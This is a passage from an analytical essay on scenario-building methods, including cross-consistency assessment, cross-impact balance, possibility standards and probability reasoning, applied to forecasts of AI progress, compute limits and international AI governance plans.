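Several smaller changes can together have the same effect. For example, the company might link three 1 GW sites, use chips that are five times as efficient and train for 300 days. This would multiply the total by 3 × 5 × 3 = 45, which is enough. Both hypotheses would be true, since no single site would have more than 1 GW. The conflict came from the added assumptions about the chips, the length of the run and the use of one site.

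The laws of nature would allow the run even at one site in 100 days, so the obstacle is what engineers can build by 2027. A gigawatt supplies about 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules in that time, or 8.6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules for each of the 10<sup>29</sup> operations. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the minimum would be only about one three-thousandth of the energy available.

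The run could become possible at a later date. Suppose that the power available to the company doubles every year and the efficiency of chips doubles every two years. The largest possible 100-day run then grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which closes the 40-fold gap in about three and a half years, so the run that was impossible in 2027 would be possible by 2031.

An analyst who calls a combination technically impossible should therefore state the date, resources and technology that the claim assumes. "Nobody can do a run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations" is too vague to check. If the analyst specifies a run in 2027, completed within 100 days on one 1 GW site, and gives the chips' efficiency, other people can check the claim and revise it when a better chip comes out. Even then, the claim covers only the size of the run. To rule out human-level AI as well, the analyst would also have to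 assume that it requires 10<sup>29</sup> operations, and developers may find methods that need fewer.

### Technically possible but politically unlikely

The resources available to a company also depend on what other people decide. If a country had 40 GW to spare but refused to let an AI company use it, the obstacle would be political rather than technical. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether people could bring the scenario about if everyone whose cooperation it needs agreed. If they could, it is technically possible, however unlikely the agreement.

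This difference is central to a dispute about *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group recommends this plan rather than predicting it, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

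In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan takes for granted the political change it depends on. He accepts that Washington and Beijing could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but says they might still find no bargain that suits them both. The plan gives Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, which is what Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Semafor's *View* is friendlier to the plan but raises a similar doubt, comparing it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

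Some of Friedman's other objections are not about politics, and would remain even if everyone agreed to the plan.

| Friedman's objection | Would agreement remove it? | Type of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing want different terms | Yes | Political |
| Congress, the courts and private owners could obstruct an American president | Yes | Political |
| Inspectors must account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years, and many of the systems they need do not exist | No | Engineering by a date |
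| Each side's data centres are deliberately vulnerable, which could tempt someone to strike first in a crisis | Only while it lasted | Instability |

Electing two willing leaders would not remove the third obstacle, the lack of monitoring equipment that works. Engineers could remove it by building that equipment, but the terms would be no more acceptable in Washington. The engineers might succeed with more money or a later deadline, so even this objection does not show that the plan will always be impossible.

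In *Plan A*, a post about further research on the proposal, Larsen (2026) defends using detailed scenarios. He thinks a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked it through concretely even once. Working through the details can show that a plan needs equipment that does not exist, but not whether governments will agree to the plan.

According to Friedman, individual authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If these figures are right, the plan is improbable and possibly unstable, but not impossible. Friedman treats it as a distant possibility, and would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

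## What scenario methods compute when they report inconsistency

When a published study calls a joint scenario inconsistent, the label often rests on analysts' judgements rather than on a derivation or a law of nature. The analysts fill in a table of judgements about their hypotheses, and a computer program lists the combinations that fail a test on those judgements. The meaning of "inconsistent" therefore depends on the test. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) contrasts two kinds of test. In one, analysts judge whether two developments can exist side by side. In the other, they judge how each development influences the others, and the program looks for combinations that those influences would keep in place. A combination can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

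### Checking every pair

Cross-consistency assessment is a test of the first kind. Ritchey demonstrates it on a model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials, the model in which the fire chiefs objected to handing out equipment without training. Its five variables, which include planning, training and equipment, correspond to hypotheses. Four have four values and one has three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768 combinations. The five variables form ten pairs, which contain 144 pairs of values. The group marks each pair of values in a matrix. A hyphen means that the two values go well together, K that they are possible together but borderline, and X that they are impossible together.

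The group makes at most 144 judgements instead of examining the 768 combinations one by one. The saving grows with the number of hypotheses. Nine hypotheses with four values each have 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of values.

A single X can remove many combinations. The X on the pair "full preparedness plan" and "base education only" removed 48. On factual grounds, a K can mean that a pair is "unlikely or far-fetched", while an X can mean that it is highly improbable. The program keeps every combination with a K and removes every combination with an X, so a small difference in how unlikely a pair seems can decide whether the combinations containing it are removed.

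Ritchey also lets groups add their own marks, such as "possible, but unrealistically expensive" or "possible, but it needs a decision from senior management". These suit many disputed pairs better than an X. A group studying AI could mark a pair "possible, but it needs a treaty", which would keep the combination in the scenario space and record the condition.

When both hypotheses run along a scale, Ritchey finds that the Xs tend to gather in two opposite corners of the matrix, where each hypothesis is at one end of its scale. The pairs that people expect lie between those corners. For example, if a group expects AI progress to slow as rules tighten, the pair that combines the fastest progress with the strictest rules will be in one of the corners where Xs are most common.

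### How much survives

In most of Ritchey's models, between 1% and 10% of the combinations survive. Johansen's 12 out of 768 (1.6%) is within this range, but the 13 out of 32 that GO-Science kept (41%) is far above it.

The share of combinations that survive shrinks as analysts add hypotheses, even if they judge each pair as generously as before, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that the group was strict. A combination of five hypotheses contains ten pairs, and all ten must pass. If a group put an X on one pair in ten at random, about 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of the combinations would survive on average. With an X on one pair in four, about 6% would survive. A combination of nine hypotheses contains 36 pairs, so an X on one pair in ten would leave about 2%. Real marks aren't random, but the share still shrinks as hypotheses are added.

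Ritchey says that models of the distant future often keep a much larger share of combinations than usual, because it is hard to rule out developments with confidence over a long period. The same should be true of AI, where forecasters have a poor record even over a few years. If a study of AI in 2040 keeps only a handful of combinations, the reader should find out which Xs removed most of the others and what the analysts knew when they entered those Xs.

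### Direct and indirect links

Before marking any values, the group has to decide whether two hypotheses constrain each other directly. If they don't, it leaves all pairs of their values blank. Ritchey insists on this because people tend to think ahead and mark two hypotheses as incompatible when they are linked only through a third. The resulting model, which he calls over-constrained, contains the same constraint twice and can exclude combinations that are possible.

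Suppose analysts describe one country's AI industry with three hypotheses:

- Foreign governments restrict the export of AI chips to the country, or they don't.
- The country has plenty of imported chips, plenty of home-made chips, or too few chips.
- Its largest training run is large or small.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The analysts put an X on the pair "export restrictions" and "plenty of imported chips", and another on the pair "too few chips" and "a large training run". Each X removes two combinations, so eight remain. In one of the eight, foreign governments restrict exports, but the country makes its own chips and trains a large model.

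An analyst adds a third X, on the pair of export restrictions and a large training run, reasoning that without imports the country would have no chips. This removes the combination of export restrictions, home-made chips and a large run, which a government that relies on export restrictions particularly needs to consider. The third X depends on the bridging premise that the country cannot make its own chips, even though home-made chips are one of the second hypothesis's values. The other two Xs already remove every combination in which the restrictions actually leave the country short of chips for a large run.

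### Conflicts that no pair contains

A pairwise check can miss a conflict among three hypotheses, as it did with the three AI labs that each scored higher than the next. Such conflicts arise easily when several projects draw on one resource. Suppose a country can spare 10 GW of power for AI in 2029, and three companies are each considering a 4 GW site there. Any two sites would need 8 GW, so every pair passes the check, but all three would need 12 GW.

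The original matrix would not show this problem, so the analysts have to notice it themselves. If they do, they can merge two of the companies into a single hypothesis with four values: neither builds, only the first builds, only the second builds, or both build. They can then put an X on the pair that combines "both build" with the third company's site.

The check also cannot detect instability. Two values get a hyphen if they can coexist, even if one would soon end the other, so the software company whose employee reads every line of AI-written code would pass.

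### Averages instead of vetoes

Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object to letting a single pair remove a combination, and cite Johansen's study as an example. They worry that planners will lose interesting futures because one pair looked wrong. In their method, people score each pair from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to +3 (strongly consistent), and the consistency of a combination is the average of its scores. With J hypotheses there are J(J − 1)/2 pairs, so

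consistency = (sum of the pair scores) ÷ (J(J − 1)/2)

They illustrate this with an invented Finnish company that sells electricity. Three of its hypotheses concern who its competitors are, how many customers switch supplier, and how fast digital technology changes. The combination of traditional competitors, few customers switching and gradual technological change scores +3 on all three pairs, so its average is 3. Replacing only the traditional competitors with new entrants from other industries changes the scores to −3, −3 and +3, and the average to −1. The second combination ranks lower, but no single score rules it out.

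The ranking can still be thousands of combinations long, so Seeve and Vilkkumaa keep the most consistent (1,000 or 10,000, for example) and use a program to find the smallest set of these that includes every value of every hypothesis. If several sets are equally small, the program selects the one whose least consistent combination has the highest consistency. For the three hypotheses above, it selects four combinations that each average 2.33. It leaves out the combination with a perfect 3 because the four already contain all its values. A reader who sees only the final set might easily think a missing combination was inconsistent, when it may have been the most consistent.

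Averaging works for judgements about how well hypotheses fit together, but it can hide a contradiction. Six hypotheses make 15 pairs. If one pair is contradictory and scores −3 while the other fourteen score +3, the average is (42 − 3)/15 = 2.6, and a future that cannot exist ranks near the top. Seeve and Vilkkumaa offer a scale whose lowest score is minus infinity, which no number of good scores can offset. Analysts could reserve that score for pairs they can prove contradictory or technically impossible and average the scores for all other pairs.

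### Adding up influences

Cross-impact balance is a test of the second kind. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it at the University of Stuttgart. The group there that works on the method has a website, ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, which recommends it for subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to think through unaided. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics.

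Analysts judge how far each value of one hypothesis promotes or hinders each value of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. They score the effect of rules on progress separately from the effect of progress on rules. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for each influence add up to zero. If strict rules promote slow progress by 2, for example, they hinder fast progress by 2.

The program then tests each combination:

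1. For each hypothesis, it adds up the influences that the rest of the combination has on each possible value. The total is that value's *impact score*.
2. It compares the impact score of the value in the combination with the scores of that value's rivals.
3. If no rival has a higher score for any hypothesis, the combination is *consistent*.

In symbols, let C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) be the influence of value k of hypothesis i on value l of hypothesis j, and let z<sub>i</sub> be the value of hypothesis i in the combination. The combination is consistent if, for every hypothesis j and every value l,

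Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l)

For each hypothesis, the program also calculates how far the value in the combination scores above the highest-scoring alternative. The smallest of these leads is the combination's *consistency value*. If it is zero, at least one hypothesis is tied, and Weimer-Jehle calls the combination marginally consistent. If it is negative, the combination has failed.

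Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each person can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. In one of the other 241, Nancy disagrees with a statement even though Helen, whose approval influences her, agrees with it. Nancy may hold that opinion when asked, but the combination is inconsistent because the scores imply that she will change her mind.

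When a combination fails, the program can replace each losing value with the one that has the highest score, test the new combination and repeat the process. Weimer-Jehle calls this *succession*. It always reaches either a consistent combination or a cycle that repeats forever. In some versions, the program changes only one losing value at a time. Weimer-Jehle shows that every version has the same consistent combinations, but the cycles can differ.

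### Three hypotheses with no stable combination

In this small matrix with invented scores, AI progress is fast or slow, rules are strict or loose, and serious AI incidents are many or few.

| Influence of | on fast progress | on strict rules | on many incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +1 | +2 |
| Slow progress | | −1 | −2 |
| Strict rules | −2 | | −1 |
| Loose rules | +2 | | +1 |
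| Many incidents | 0 | +2 | |
| Few incidents | 0 | −2 | |

The scores for slow progress, loose rules and few incidents are the same with the opposite sign, so strict rules have an influence of +2 on slow progress. The scores are based on fairly ordinary beliefs: strict rules slow developers down, incidents lead governments to tighten the rules, and fast progress leads to more incidents.

Consider the combination of fast progress, strict rules and many incidents:

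| Hypothesis | Score of its value | Score of the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | fast: −2 | slow: +2 | fails |
| Rules | strict: 1 + 2 = +3 | loose: −3 | passes |
| Incidents | many: 2 − 1 = +1 | few: −1 | passes |

The combination is inconsistent because strict rules favour slow progress. The other seven are inconsistent as well. With these scores, fast progress always leads to many incidents, then to strict rules, and then to slow progress, so no combination with fast progress can last. Slow progress leads to few incidents, then to loose rules, and then to fast progress, so no combination with slow progress can last either.

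Succession shows what happens instead. Starting from the combination in the table, it runs through six combinations and returns to the first:

| Step | Progress | Rules | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | strict | many |
| 2 | slow | strict | many |
| 3 | slow | strict | few |
| 4 | slow | loose | few |
| 5 | fast | loose | few |
| 6 | fast | loose | many |

This cycle is believable. Strict rules slow progress, incidents become rarer, governments relax the rules, progress picks up, incidents return and governments tighten the rules again. The two remaining combinations are fast-strict-few and slow-loose-many. If the program changes all the losing values at once, these two alternate with each other. If it changes only the value that loses by the most, both lead into the cycle of six, so the alternation comes from how the program updates the values, not from the scores.

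An ordinary thermostat produces the same result. It turns the heating off when the room is warm and on when the room is cold. The room warms when the heating is on and cools when the heating is off. None of the four combinations of heating and temperature is consistent, but the room is always in one of them.

A combination that fails this test would not sustain itself if the scores were right, but it need not be contradictory or impossible. Fast progress with strict rules and many incidents is part of the cycle, so on these scores it should recur, though the scores don't indicate how long it would last each time. This test rejects all eight combinations, whereas cross-consistency assessment based on the same beliefs would probably keep them all, since any two of the values can coexist for a while.

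### Changing one score

If the effect of strict rules changes from −2 to +1 for fast progress and from +2 to −1 for slow progress, and nothing else changes, fast progress scores higher than slow progress under strict rules as well as loose ones. Fast progress still leads to many incidents, and many incidents still lead to strict rules. The combination of fast progress, strict rules and many incidents is now the only one that passes all three tests. The other seven combinations all lead to it within three steps.

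One could defend the new score by arguing that licences make the public trust AI and so attract customers and investors. The result can also change if strict rules still hinder fast progress. Suppose they hinder it by 2, and heavy investment, which the original matrix leaves out, promotes it by 3 whatever the rules are. Under strict rules the total is −2 + 3 = +1, and the same combination becomes the only stable one. The original verdict therefore depended partly on leaving out investment.

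It also depended on the fact, proved by Weimer-Jehle, that the results stay the same if we multiply all the influences on one hypothesis by any positive number. In the original matrix, only rules influence progress, so we could replace the 2s in that column with 0.1s and every combination would still fail. In this method, rules that delay each new model by a week would therefore have the same effect as rules that stop training altogether. An analyst may have meant only that strict rules slow AI down somewhat, but in the calculation this becomes the claim that progress under strict rules is slow. These claims differ because, if AI would otherwise have improved twice as quickly as it did from 2024 to 2026, strict rules could cut its speed by a third and it would still count as fast by the definition in the opening table.

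Weimer-Jehle also proves that for any set of combinations, there is a matrix that makes exactly those combinations consistent, although it may need extra hypotheses. No combination is inconsistent under all possible scores, so the exclusions come from the scores and the choice of hypotheses. The program also cannot check definitions, so if analysts mistakenly gave positive scores to two contradictory values, the combination could pass.

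### Eleven futures out of four million

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has used cross-impact balance on a much larger scale. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the world in 2040 with eleven hypotheses, on subjects such as energy, health, conflict and information technology. These have 45 values in total, which make 4.05 million combinations. The team entered more than 1,800 scores, and only 11 combinations were consistent, about one in 370,000.

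Nine of the 11 futures resemble one another, with poverty, inequality, authoritarian rule and violence, and the team groups them under the name Illiberal Decline. The tenth, Mad Max, is a general collapse. The eleventh, Hope, has strong democracies, low inequality and a managed rollout of information technology.

| Future | Consistent combinations | Combinations that lead there | Consistency value |
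|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | about 3,040,000 | 0 |
| Mad Max | 1 | about 540,000 | 1 |
| Hope | 1 | about 11,000 | 2 |

These figures add up to about 3.59 million. The other 460,000 or so combinations don't lead to any of the 11, presumably because they end in cycles.

The consistency value of zero means that each of the nine combinations in Illiberal Decline includes at least one tie. Two of the nine differ only on global warming, which is above 4°C in one and between 2.5 and 4°C in the other. Their values for the other ten hypotheses are the same and exert the same influences, so the two levels of warming must have equal scores, or one of the combinations would have failed. If the team had required every value to score higher than its alternatives, only Mad Max and Hope would have been left. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in their scores to be mostly unbiased and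 to cancel out, but a one-point error in a single score could break a tie and remove any of the nine.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues also use scores in an unusual way. A larger number means that they are more confident of an influence, not that the influence is stronger, as it would for Weimer-Jehle. A weak influence that they are sure about can therefore outweigh a strong one that they doubt. They enter a zero if an influence is negligible, if opposing influences cancel out, or if they are too uncertain to judge. In the last case, the calculation proceeds as if there were no influence. They acknowledge that their values affect their judgements, and they plan to publish the reasons for every score so that others can substitute their own.

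### From stable to probable

Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that the 11 combinations are the world's most probable futures because they are stable. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* claims only that the method identifies *possible* stable futures, whose parts support one another. Inferring that stable futures are probable also requires assuming that the world will have reached a stable state by 2040. The thermostat example shows how that assumption can fail, because a system that keeps changing spends no time in a stable combination.

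The number of combinations that lead to a future does not measure its probability either. About 75% of the 4.05 million combinations lead to Illiberal Decline, but that would be its probability only if history started from a combination drawn at random, and history starts from the present. The analysts can also change the percentage by splitting one value into two, which adds combinations without changing anything in the world.

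None of the 11 futures contains a war between great powers, although the team listed it as one of five values for conflict. Under their scores, such a war is not part of any lasting state of the world. This may well be right, since most wars end, but a defence ministry would still need to consider one. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) raises the related objection that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are a poor basis for assessing risk, where an estimate may be too high but should not be too low. If a planner gives every inconsistent combination a probability of zero, the estimate leaves out all the harm those combinations could do while they last.

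The method can also reveal futures that people have overlooked. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applies it to the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and warns that poor consistency checks can artificially narrow the range of futures people consider. According to Kosow, this analysis found that the panel's storylines varied widely in consistency and that several fully consistent combinations were missing. The panel's writers may have left these out because they never thought of them, not because they rejected them.

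Kosow also reports a criticism from researchers who study how societies change. They argue that inconsistencies are signs of change, so planners should pay attention to slightly inconsistent combinations as well as stable ones. The Cascade team, for example, is looking for a feasible path from the present to Hope, which differs from each of the other ten consistent combinations in several respects. If the world changes in one respect at a time, the last combination before Hope must be inconsistent under the model.

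## Combinations neither proved possible nor proved impossible

For most combinations of AI hypotheses, nobody has found a contradiction or a technical obstacle, but nobody has shown that the combination is possible in the world as we know it either. One example is the earlier story in which slow progress and strict rules still lead to human-level AI. The story proves that the three hypotheses are logically compatible, but it assumes that AI falls just short of human experts at the end of 2026. If the gap is much wider, the story cannot happen as told.

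Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has studied what to do with such cases, mainly in climate science. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) calls a possibility "verified" if someone has shown that it is consistent with our background knowledge, and "falsified" if someone has shown that this knowledge rules it out. A verified possibility may still never happen. A coherent story is not enough for verification, because it also has to fit the facts we already have.

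### Betz's two policies

Planners can treat the unsettled cases in two ways. Those who follow *modal inductivism*, which Betz also calls modal verificationism, count a scenario as possible only if someone has shown that it is. Those who follow *modal falsificationism* count every scenario as possible until someone shows that it isn't. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) describes a similar choice about whether the burden of proof falls on the person who says a scenario is possible or on the person who denies it.

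Inductivism keeps the list short and gives a reason for every entry, so nobody can force a ministry to prepare for something just by imagining it. But Betz (2009), in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*, calls this policy "severely flawed", and his *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016) gives an example of what it can miss. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on simulations, although the models were known to lack an important mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had shown that a larger rise was impossible, but the range excluded it because the models couldn't produce one.

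Falsificationism would have kept the larger rise on the list. Its drawback is that the list may be endless. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, Betz (2009) accepts that climate science cannot find firm upper limits on warming with this method. He argues that this is a reason to cut emissions more drastically rather than reject the method.

His answer works for climate because cutting emissions helps against the whole range of warming. But AI scenarios that no one has refuted can justify opposite policies. In one, a strict licensing law prevents a disaster. In another, the same law drives developers to a country with no safety rules, and the disaster happens there. Counting both as possible doesn't tell us whether to pass the law.

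Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, treats the choice between the policies as a dilemma, and his *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) suggests avoiding it by reporting the different kinds of possibility separately. A minister would then see which scenarios analysts had verified, which they had refuted and which they had only described. This is more honest than a single list, but it makes some familiar decision rules harder to use. Suppose the minister wants the policy with the least bad worst case:

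| Policy | Worst verified outcome | Worst unrefuted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licence AI developers | Mild recession | War |
| Leave them alone | Deep recession | Deep recession |

The minister should license developers if only verified outcomes count, but leave them alone if unrefuted outcomes count too. Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for the general point that drawing the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as choosing the decision rule.

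Curry's six-grade scale divides the unsettled cases more finely. She calls a scenario "borderline impossible" if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. That label would be misleading for AI, where experts disagree about a great deal and their disagreement may show only that nobody knows whether a scenario is possible.

### A standard between the two

Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, argues that taking seriously everything our knowledge fails to exclude is too loose a standard, because the least informed person would then have the most possibilities to consider. His example is a six-year-old who wonders whether a neighbour of the same age has hacked an offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. Nothing the child knows about hacking rules this out, but it couldn't happen. Katzav finds verification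 in Betz's sense too strict, because it requires consistency with everything we know. Even the most thorough climate study can check only part of that knowledge, so scientists who waited for verification might never give any advice.

Katzav proposes that a scenario counts as possible if we don't know that it is false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximates "the basic way things are" in its field. In practice, someone must show that circumstances and mechanisms similar to the real ones could bring it about. For example, carbon dioxide from human activity may delay the next ice age. Early estimates of the delay came from extremely simple models, and Katzav thinks it would have been unwise to base decisions on them. In his view, scientists established the possibility only when models that crudely captured the climate's structure also produced a delay.

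To meet this standard, a claim about AI needs more support than a story but less than a proof. For example, someone who claims that progress could stay fast under strict licensing would have to explain how licensed companies would get enough chips and staff, and why waiting for approval would not hold them up. The word "approximates" is hard to apply because researchers have no well-tested theory of how training produces particular abilities. A strict reader could therefore reject almost any scenario for 2040, while a lenient reader could accept most of them.

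### Whether to use probabilities at all

Giving each scenario a probability does not necessarily solve the problem, because, as Betz warns, people often base these probabilities on sources that cannot support them. One mistake is to treat the share of scenarios with some feature as the probability of that feature. Betz criticises a review of 162 energy scenarios for inferring from them which renewable sources were more likely to play an important role. The scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, so their proportions are not probabilities. Another mistake is to trust an expert's probability estimate without evidence that the expert can forecast the matter in question.

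A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times with a pundit who knows nothing about two obscure sports teams. Both say 50:50, but only the statistician has evidence for it. Katzav makes the same point about low probabilities. We can give a supervolcanic eruption this century a low probability because we know such eruptions are rare. We don't yet know whether the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs could add much to sea levels by 2100, and giving it the same low probability would obscure this lack of knowledge.

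Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, replies that refusing to use probabilities throws away knowledge too. If models show only what is possible, we learn nothing from them about the extremes they miss, and they will usually miss some. If each model's result were a random draw from the true distribution of outcomes, it would take fourteen models to have even a 50% chance of including an outcome whose true probability was 5% (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.51). Someone who uses probabilities can widen the range to allow for missed extremes.

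Katzav answers that widening the range doesn't help much when all the models have the same fault. Climate models from around 2010 could simulate the collapse of a major Atlantic current, but only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as scientists think caused past collapses. No curve fitted to their results would show how likely a real collapse was. I think he is right about such cases, but they don't justify ignoring probabilities everywhere. Dethier asks only that we judge case by case.

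Scientists round their measurements at the end of a calculation, because rounding at every step can produce a large error. Dethier also suggests that they could likewise calculate with probabilities and sort the results into possible and impossible only at the end. In a scenario study that uses cross-consistency assessment, by contrast, an analyst who puts an X on a highly improbable pair rounds its probability down to zero at the start.

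### Why zero is special

A contradiction has a probability of exactly zero. The rules of probability give 1 to any statement that is true in every possible situation, such as "either the law requires a licence or it doesn't". The probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1, so the denial of such a statement, which is a contradiction, gets 0. But an analyst can mistake a combination for a contradiction, as Ritchey did with his second pair of shelter policies, and then its probability need not be zero.

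The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after we observe some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H)]

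If P(H) is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the answer, however strongly the evidence favours H. (If the evidence was impossible without H, the bottom is zero as well and the formula gives no answer at all.)

Suppose two analysts consider the hypothesis that AI progress would stay fast for years under a strict licensing law. One gives it a probability of one in a million, and the other gives it zero. The law passes, and they check progress every six months. Each fast half-year is 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For simplicity, assume the half-years are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true.

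| Fast half-years observed | Analyst who began at one in a million | Analyst who began at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 0% |

After two years, the first analyst has almost completely changed her mind, while the second can change his only by abandoning the calculation and starting again with a new probability. People do start again in practice, but a scenario team that has deleted a combination may not be looking for the evidence that would lead it to reconsider.

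### What two probabilities imply about the combination

Probabilities for single hypotheses limit the probability of their combination. For any two hypotheses A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit holds because A and B together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one is true, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1.

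Suppose an analyst gives fast progress a probability of 0.9 and constrained development a probability of 0.4. Out of 100 equally likely futures, progress would be fast in 90 and slow in 10, and development would be constrained in 40. At most 10 of those 40 can have slow progress, so between 30 and 40 futures combine constrained development with fast progress. The combination therefore has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. If the hypotheses were independent, it would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

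An analyst with these numbers cannot give the combination zero probability, because that would require the two original probabilities to add up to no more than 1. The numbers imply that progress is fast in at least three-quarters of the constrained futures, since 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Someone who thinks that constraints almost always make progress slow must lower one of the two original probabilities.

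The check is less useful for moderate probabilities. If fast progress has probability 0.5 and constraint 0.4, the combination can have any probability from 0 to 0.4, so the analyst has to judge how the truth of one hypothesis would affect the probability of the other. The lower limit also falls as hypotheses are added. For three, it is the sum of their probabilities minus 2, so if each has probability 0.9, the combination is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.7.

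### When the argument itself may be wrong

Analysts sometimes have an argument that a combination is extremely improbable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that its probability also depends on whether the argument is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a sound argument would make a combination a one-in-a-million event. There is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case the combination has a probability of 10%. Then

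P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The answer is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the figure in the argument. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Lowering the argument's figure from one in a million to one in a billion would therefore make no noticeable difference, but checking the argument until the chance of a flaw fell to 1% would reduce the total to about 0.1%. A second argument could help even more if it relied on different assumptions. If each argument had an independent 5% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 0.25% of the time. If the same 10% applied when both were flawed, the total would be about 0.025%.

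Ord and his colleagues were asking whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the earth. They give examples of experts who made serious mistakes in careful calculations. In 1954, for instance, the hydrogen bomb in the American test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

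Betz uses the same collider to show that ruling out every known way something could happen does not prove it impossible. A safety group argued that the machine could not produce a black hole that would swallow the earth, because no consistent physical theory allowed such a black hole to be both stable and able to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but points out that physicists may not have thought of every theory. An AI analyst would make the same mistake by refuting three ways progress could stay fast under strict rules and concluding that no other way exists.

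The formula is easy to misuse. The 10% in the example is the probability the analyst would give the combination if the argument failed, and the analyst needs separate reasons for it. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a bad argument against the claim that a wizard will take over the AI industry doesn't make that claim 10% likely. The formula makes the most difference when the combination would be fairly plausible without the argument, as is the case for many combinations that AI studies exclude.

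### How often "impossible" events happen

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected evidence on how far to trust experts who call something impossible. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events, and by 2003 he had about 82,000 estimates. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. To test whether the estimates were realistic, Tetlock grouped them by size and compared the probabilities in each group with how often the events happened.

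Summaries of the study usually report that about 15% of the events experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that about a quarter of the events they called nearly certain did not. If the experts' judgments of impossibility had been accurate, the first figure would have been close to zero.

We should not give every excluded AI scenario a 15% chance. A random choice among three answers is right a third of the time, so the experts' "impossible" carried some information. The estimates were also not independent, since several experts often answered the same question and one surprise could make all of them wrong. Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics, where "impossible" usually meant that the expert was very confident. His figure is therefore most relevant to exclusions based on what governments or companies would never do, and has little bearing on those based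 on a contradiction or a law of physics.

### Coherent but improbable

A scenario can be free of contradictions, describe a believable mechanism at every step, and still be very unlikely. Suppose a story about AI in 2035 has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 1%.

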